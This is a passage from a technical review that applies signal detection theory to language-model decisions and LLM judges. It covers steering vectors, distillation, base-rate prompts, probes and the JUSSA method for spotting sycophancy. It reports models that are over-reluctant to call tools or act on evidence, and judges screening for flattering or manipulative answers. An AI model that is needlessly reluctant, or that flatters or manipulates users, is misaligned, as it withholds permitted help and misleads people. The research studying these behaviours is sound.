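The right answer is yes if ΔU is above zero. In a very dry room (v = −2), ΔU is +2 for a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture and −3 for an industrial dehumidifier that removes three. In a dangerously wet room (v = +3), ΔU is −2 for the same humidifier and +3 for the dehumidifier.

The researchers then fitted a curve to how often each of 44 open models said yes at each score:

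P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)),

where σ is the logistic function. The slope a plays the role of d', because a discerning model's yes-rate rises steeply with the evidence. The crossing point τ plays the role of c. A model with a τ of 2 is as likely to say yes as no only when the tool brings the object two steps closer to normal.

Without reasoning, 18 of the 21 models whose crossing point, τ, the researchers could measure well were reluctant to act. However, the models responded to the direction of the evidence and hardly at all to its amount. The median yes-rate was 13% to 17% for all harmful tools and 40% to 52% for all the others, including tools that overshot and left the object no better off. In nine of the 21 models, the yes-rate never reached 50%, so their τ comes only from where the fitted curve crosses that level.

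The crossing point also depends on sensitivity. Across these models, τ was almost exactly −0.09 + 3.22c/d'. For a model with a c of 0.5, doubling d' from 0.8 to 1.6 would lower τ from 1.9 to 0.9 with no change in c. A fall in τ is therefore evidence of a criterion shift only if the slope has stayed about the same.

Some of the apparent reluctance may be a bias toward the word "No". The researchers tested this by reversing the question for 16 models, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "No" to both versions, and these four models' thresholds were close to neutral once the researchers separated out this bias. The other twelve remained reluctant. An evaluator could test a judge the same way, by asking whether an answer is correct and, separately, whether it is wrong.

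A model's sensitivity on FLIPACT predicted its d' on three of four other benchmarks about when to act, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.70. Its crossing point predicted its criterion, c, poorly, with correlations close to zero on two benchmarks, 0.19 on a third, and 0.51 on the fourth, where the result depended on three models. If judges are similar, a judge's leniency about code would be a poor predictor of its leniency about essays.

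The pairing of tools and states could be adapted to judges by showing each answer with one question that it answers correctly and another that it doesn't. The answer's length, citations and style would be identical in both cases, so a preference for them couldn't explain why the judge accepted it with one question and rejected it with the other. The two questions would have to be similar, since an answer on the wrong topic is easy to reject.

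### What moved the slope and what moved the crossing point

The researchers built a steering vector from each model's own yes and no answers on FLIPACT and added it while the model decided whether to call a software tool. With the vector added, Mistral-Small-24B called the tool on 55% of requests, up from 37%. Its criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points. Of the 16 models tested, 11 became significantly more ready to act, but only four passed all the further checks, including a comparison with random vectors.

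These results can't show that steering leaves sensitivity (d') unchanged, because the researchers considered only strengths at which d' stayed within 25% of its original value. In a smaller test that avoids this problem, they chose the vector and its strength by accuracy on one half of FLIPACT and measured the effect on the other half. For Qwen3.5-9B, the criterion c fell from +0.75 to +0.42, d' changed by only 0.02, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Qwen3.5-27B gave a similar result. These results match what the constant-shift derivation predicts, even though the researchers added the vector at a middle layer.

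Two further experiments retrained the models, so they aren't inference-time corrections, but they show the contrast clearly. In the first, called distillation, each model learned to imitate its own steered copy. In the second, each model learned from the correct answers. The table gives results on questions that were not used in either kind of training.

| Model | a before | a, distilled | a, correct answers | τ before | τ, distilled | τ, correct answers |
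|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Distillation moved the crossing point a long way and didn't significantly change any slope, though the estimates for Qwen3-8B and Mistral are too imprecise to rule out a change. It raised accuracy by one to five points. Training on correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points. Slopes rose two- to fourfold in three models and by about 60% in Qwen3.5-9B. This training also moved the threshold. If Qwen3-8B's d' rose in proportion to its slope, that alone would have lowered τ to about 1.0, but τ fell to zero. The gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

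The direction of the distilled shift carried over to six other benchmarks, where c fell in all 23 tests, but the size of the shift varied widely. c fell by 0.55 to 1.97 on QuestBench, which takes yes-or-no answers, and by 0.04 to 0.07 on When2Call, where the model picks one of four replies. Much of the shift was a new preference for the word "Yes". Distillation raised Qwen3-8B's rate of acting by 30 points when "Yes" meant acting and lowered it by 11 points when "No" meant acting.

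QuestBench also provides a real example of the error that unequal spreads can cause. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72, but its AUC, calculated from the probabilities of its answers, fell by 0.012. The z-ROC had a slope of 1.42 before distillation. Lowering c by 1.99 along a line with that slope raises z(F) by 1.64 and the apparent d' by 0.42 times that amount, or 0.69. Almost all of the apparent gain in discernment therefore came from moving along the same curve.

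Built-in reasoning, which a developer can switch on without retraining, significantly raised the slope in all four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but in none of the larger ones. In three larger models it mainly lowered the threshold, τ. Qwen3.5-27B's τ fell from 2.67 to 1.57, while its slope went from 0.57 to 0.53. So when reasoning improves accuracy, the cause could be higher sensitivity in one model and a shifted threshold in another from the same family.

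Whether a threshold shift helps depends on the model's initial threshold. On five benchmarks, steering five models toward acting lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of item) in 12 of 25 cases. When the researchers used 50 labelled examples per benchmark to choose the direction and strength, steering improved five cases and harmed one. Where the answer was a single word or letter, adding a constant to its log-odds instead of steering improved five of 20 cases and harmed none. A developer who can read a judge's output probabilities may therefore be able to correct its threshold without access to its activations.

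### Fear, damaged buildings and a handful of false alarms

*FearCaut-Qwen* reaches a different conclusion about adjusting output probabilities. Its model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes a structured description of a building from photographs taken after an earthquake, then uses that description, similar past cases and a set of rules to rate the building Green, Yellow or Red. A hit is a Red rating for an unsafe building, and a false alarm is a Red rating for a building whose correct label is Green or Yellow.

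The steering vector is the model's average activation for frightening photographs minus its average for neutral ones. The photographs came from an unrelated collection, with images of disasters and damaged buildings filtered out. The table shows results for 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings rated Red | Other buildings rated Red | d' | c |
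|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 of 37 | 0 of 28 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Fear vector added | 28 of 37 | 10 of 28 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear vector subtracted | 0 of 37 | 0 of 28 | −0.11 | +2.17 |
| Random vector added | 12 of 37 | 2 of 28 | 0.92 | +0.90 |
| Red threshold lowered on output probabilities | 25 of 37 | 13 of 28 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

The study compares the changes in sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) and calls the larger one dominant. It classifies a result as a criterion shift without a change in sensitivity only if d' changed by at most 0.10. Adding the fear vector lowered c by 1.52 and d' by 0.49, so the criterion shift was dominant, but d' changed too much for the result to meet that condition.

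The fall in d' is much less certain than the shift in c, because the unsteered model had no false alarms. Its d' of 1.52 depends on the half-case correction for a rate of zero. One false alarm would have reduced it to 1.03, the same as with the fear vector, while c would still have fallen by about 1.3. A tolerance of 0.10 is not very informative when a single building can change d' by 0.49. The d' for the subtracted vector is even less informative, because the model never outputs Red with that vector.

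For the last row of the table, the study lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's probabilities to get the same 38 Red ratings as with steering, and d' dropped to 0.53. Steering therefore reduced d' by 0.49 compared with the unsteered model's usual operating point, but raised it by 0.50 compared with this equally lenient one. The second comparison is fairer because the line joining the two unsteered points has a z-ROC slope of only about 0.5, and d' falls along such a line as the threshold drops. However, it favours steering by only three more hits and three fewer false alarms, which is too few to establish a gain in sensitivity or to show that steering is better than adjusting the output probabilities.

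The fear vector's effect on the threshold is better supported. A random vector of the same length added only four Red ratings, and a happiness vector raised hits by one. Perhaps most relevant for judges, steering only while the model described the photographs produced 94% of the rise in hits. Steering only the final rating, with the description and retrieved cases held fixed, produced 6%.

The descriptions changed, with 21 becoming more severe and 15 less severe, so a lower c didn't mean that the model applied a lower threshold to the same description. Many judges also write an analysis before giving a verdict. If a correction changes such a judge's criterion, an evaluator could keep the analysis the same and apply the correction only to the verdict, to test whether the change comes through the analysis or arises at the verdict.

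### Stating the base rate and reversing the options

If signal detection theory describes a model's decisions, telling the model that one answer is more common should change c but not d'. Laubrock tested this on six open base models and on versions of them trained further as assistants. The models read German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, and answered whether a person or an AI had written each one. Laubrock took the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human" as the evidence, and calculated d' from the AUC of this difference.

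In one manipulation, the prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. In another, the two answer options swapped places. The results were close to the theory's predictions, but d' wasn't perfectly constant:

| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d' |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Answer options reversed | 0.78 | 0.16 |
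| Any base-rate sentence added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

These are average sizes, ignoring direction. In 24 of the 72 comparisons of base rates, c didn't move at all, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, c moved reliably in all 14 and d' in three. The changes in d' had no consistent direction. In studies of debiasing prompts, a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in d' may come from rewording a prompt in a way that has nothing to do with bias.

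The size of the threshold shift was much less predictable. Raising the share of AI texts from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal observer would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40. After assistant training, five of the six models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because their log-odds had become more extreme overall. Changing the wording to name the human share first instead of the AI share cut the shift in the trained Gemma 3-4B from 10.65 to 5.61.

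Telling a judge that most answers in a batch are wrong may therefore make it stricter, but how much stricter is hard to predict. A developer who knows the share of correct answers would do better to use labelled examples to set the threshold on the judge's scores.

### When activations contain more than the answer uses

A model may discern poorly because it lacks the necessary information or because it fails to use information it has. To tell these apart, Laubrock trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict a text's author from the model's activations. Their median d' on new texts was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper articles and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were far worse, and many had a negative d'. The trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper articles. It gave more weight to "AI" for texts by people than for texts by an AI,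 which a badly placed threshold can't explain.

A little geometry shows how sensitivity can rise without any new information about the text. Suppose that the average activations for the two kinds of text are a distance D apart, measured in standard deviations, and that the noise is the same in every direction. The model bases its answer on where the activation lies along some direction of its own, at an angle θ to the line between the two averages. Its sensitivity is then

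d' = D cos θ.

With a D of 2.66 and an angle θ of 84 degrees, d' is 0.28. Turning the model's direction so that θ is 60 degrees would raise d' to 1.33 without changing the activations. Above 90 degrees, d' is negative. Adding a constant vector moves every activation equally and leaves θ unchanged, whereas a prompt can change the computation between the text and the answer.

Labelled examples in the prompt raised sensitivity. With 16 examples, d' rose reliably in eight of 11 tests on the chats and four of six on the textbook summaries. On the chats, d' went from −0.21 to +0.48 for the base version of Gemma 3-4B and from −0.68 to +0.15 for the base version of Qwen3-8B. Two examples barely helped. The examples showed which features went with which label but contained no information about the text being judged. These results are good evidence that a correction made entirely in the prompt can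 do more than move a threshold, though the models' answers remained much worse than the probes.

The probes may overstate how much a model could improve. Each was trained on labelled texts of the same kind as those it was tested on, and a classifier that used only word frequencies did equally well. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to the chats, the probes' d' was about −0.5, because features that marked AI articles were more common in human chats. There may be no single direction that a model should use for every kind of text.

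Training the model itself had the same limitation. Adding 1,994 correctly labelled news texts to OLMo 2's training data raised its d' from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper articles and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chats. A judge tuned on one kind of answer could likewise become worse than chance on another.

Judging whether statements are true is closer to grading. For negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d' of only 0.80, and those of Apertus, an open Swiss model, had a d' of −0.88. In both models, a probe trained on statements without "not" ordered the negated ones backwards. The two models may have been judging whether the city and country belonged together and ignoring the negation. Ordinary fine-tuning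 on example conversations raised d' to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest measurable value, for Apertus.

Laubrock also reproduced most of this repair at inference time, without changing the base models' weights. The experiment replaced each base model's layer-16 activations after the statement with those its fine-tuned version had computed for the same statement. OLMo 2's d' rose from 0.63 to 3.26, and Apertus's rose from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for this smaller set. An activation edit can therefore greatly increase sensitivity if it differs for each input, which a constant steering vector does not. This isn't a practical correction, since it requires a second model that can already do the task.

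### Giving the judge a more honest answer to compare

JUSSA (Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives) also gives the judge something different for each input, but as text, in the form of an alternative answer produced with steering. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) has judges look for subtle dishonesty, such as flattery that contains no false statement. *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury, McBeth and Nguyen, 2025), a summary of that work, argues that steering may be more valuable for evaluation than for training, because models might learn to work around it if developers used it to make them safer during training.

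In the main experiment, a small model, Gemma-2-2B, commented on 300 poems. One prompt asked it to answer objectively, and another provoked flattery by adding that the user really liked the poem. Eshuijs and colleagues trained a steering vector on a single example to make the honest comment more likely even after the provoking prompt. The steered model then wrote an alternative to each comment. The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, rated each original and its alternative side by side for sycophancy from 1 to 10, but only the original's score counted.

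The table compares JUSSA with a judge that saw one comment alone and with one that saw the objective and provoked comments together. The last two columns apply the two-threshold formulas for ties, where m is the average evidence that the provoked comment is the more sycophantic and τ is the size of the difference needed to avoid equal scores. (This τ is not the crossing point on FLIPACT.)

| What the judge saw | Mean score, objective comment | Mean score, provoked comment | Provoked scored higher | Equal | Provoked scored lower | m | τ |
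|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comment | 1.57 | 2.46 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 1.0% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Comment and steered alternative | 3.53 | 6.00 | 76.7% | 20.7% | 2.7% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Both comments | 3.22 | 4.65 | 88.7% | 0% | 11.3% | 1.7 | 0 |

JUSSA raised the scores of both honest and flattering comments and widened the gap between them from 0.9 to 2.5 points. The judge also put far more pairs in the right order, but most of this improvement came from breaking ties. When the two comments in a pair received different scores, the single-comment judge was already right about 98% of the time, compared with 97% for JUSSA. In the two-threshold model, τ fell by more than half, while m rose by about 0.4, an increase that could be due to chance.

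The judge probably produced ties because it used so little of its scale. Its mean score of 1.57 on a scale that starts at 1 implies that most comments received the lowest score, which would hide small differences. Taking the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, might reveal some of those differences without a steered alternative. Comparing the two methods on the same comments would show how much of JUSSA's benefit comes from the added evidence.

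The higher scores would matter in practice, because a judge that screens comments one at a time needs a fixed cut-off. With JUSSA, the average honest comment scored higher than the average flattering comment did without it. A cut-off chosen for the original judge would therefore reject many more honest comments, and a developer would have to choose a new one. The mean scores aren't enough to calculate d' and c, because they don't give the hit and false-alarm rates at any cut-off.

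Eshuijs and colleagues also tested 520 questions designed to provoke 13 kinds of manipulation, such as false urgency or a misleading choice of evidence. Scores again rose for both kinds of answer, and more for the manipulative ones, with both GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In an example in *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty*, an answer about essay writing that subtly promoted AI assistance scored 3 on its own and 7 when the judge also saw the alternative answer. The vector came from one example of false credentials but helped with other kinds of manipulation. It helped little with false credentials, false dilemmas and false causal claims, where even a judge that saw both answers often found little difference.

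In the simple model, steering the judge produces a constant shift, but an alternative answer can affect each verdict differently and so could improve discernment. If the original is honest, the alternative should be nearly the same and give the judge little reason to object, while a flattering original should stand out. This method doesn't change the judge's activations, so the judge can be a closed commercial model, and only the model that writes the alternatives has to allow steering.

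The steered alternative may introduce a bias of its own. If the steered model is harsher about every poem, sincere praise for a good poem will look like flattery by comparison. The rise in scores for objective comments may reflect this. To test for this bias, an evaluator could include poems that deserve praise and count how often the judge marks down an honest compliment. A second control would replace the steered alternative with another unsteered answer from the same model. If the judge then separated honest from flattering comments just as well, the benefit would come from having any alternative to compare, and the steering vector would be unnecessary.
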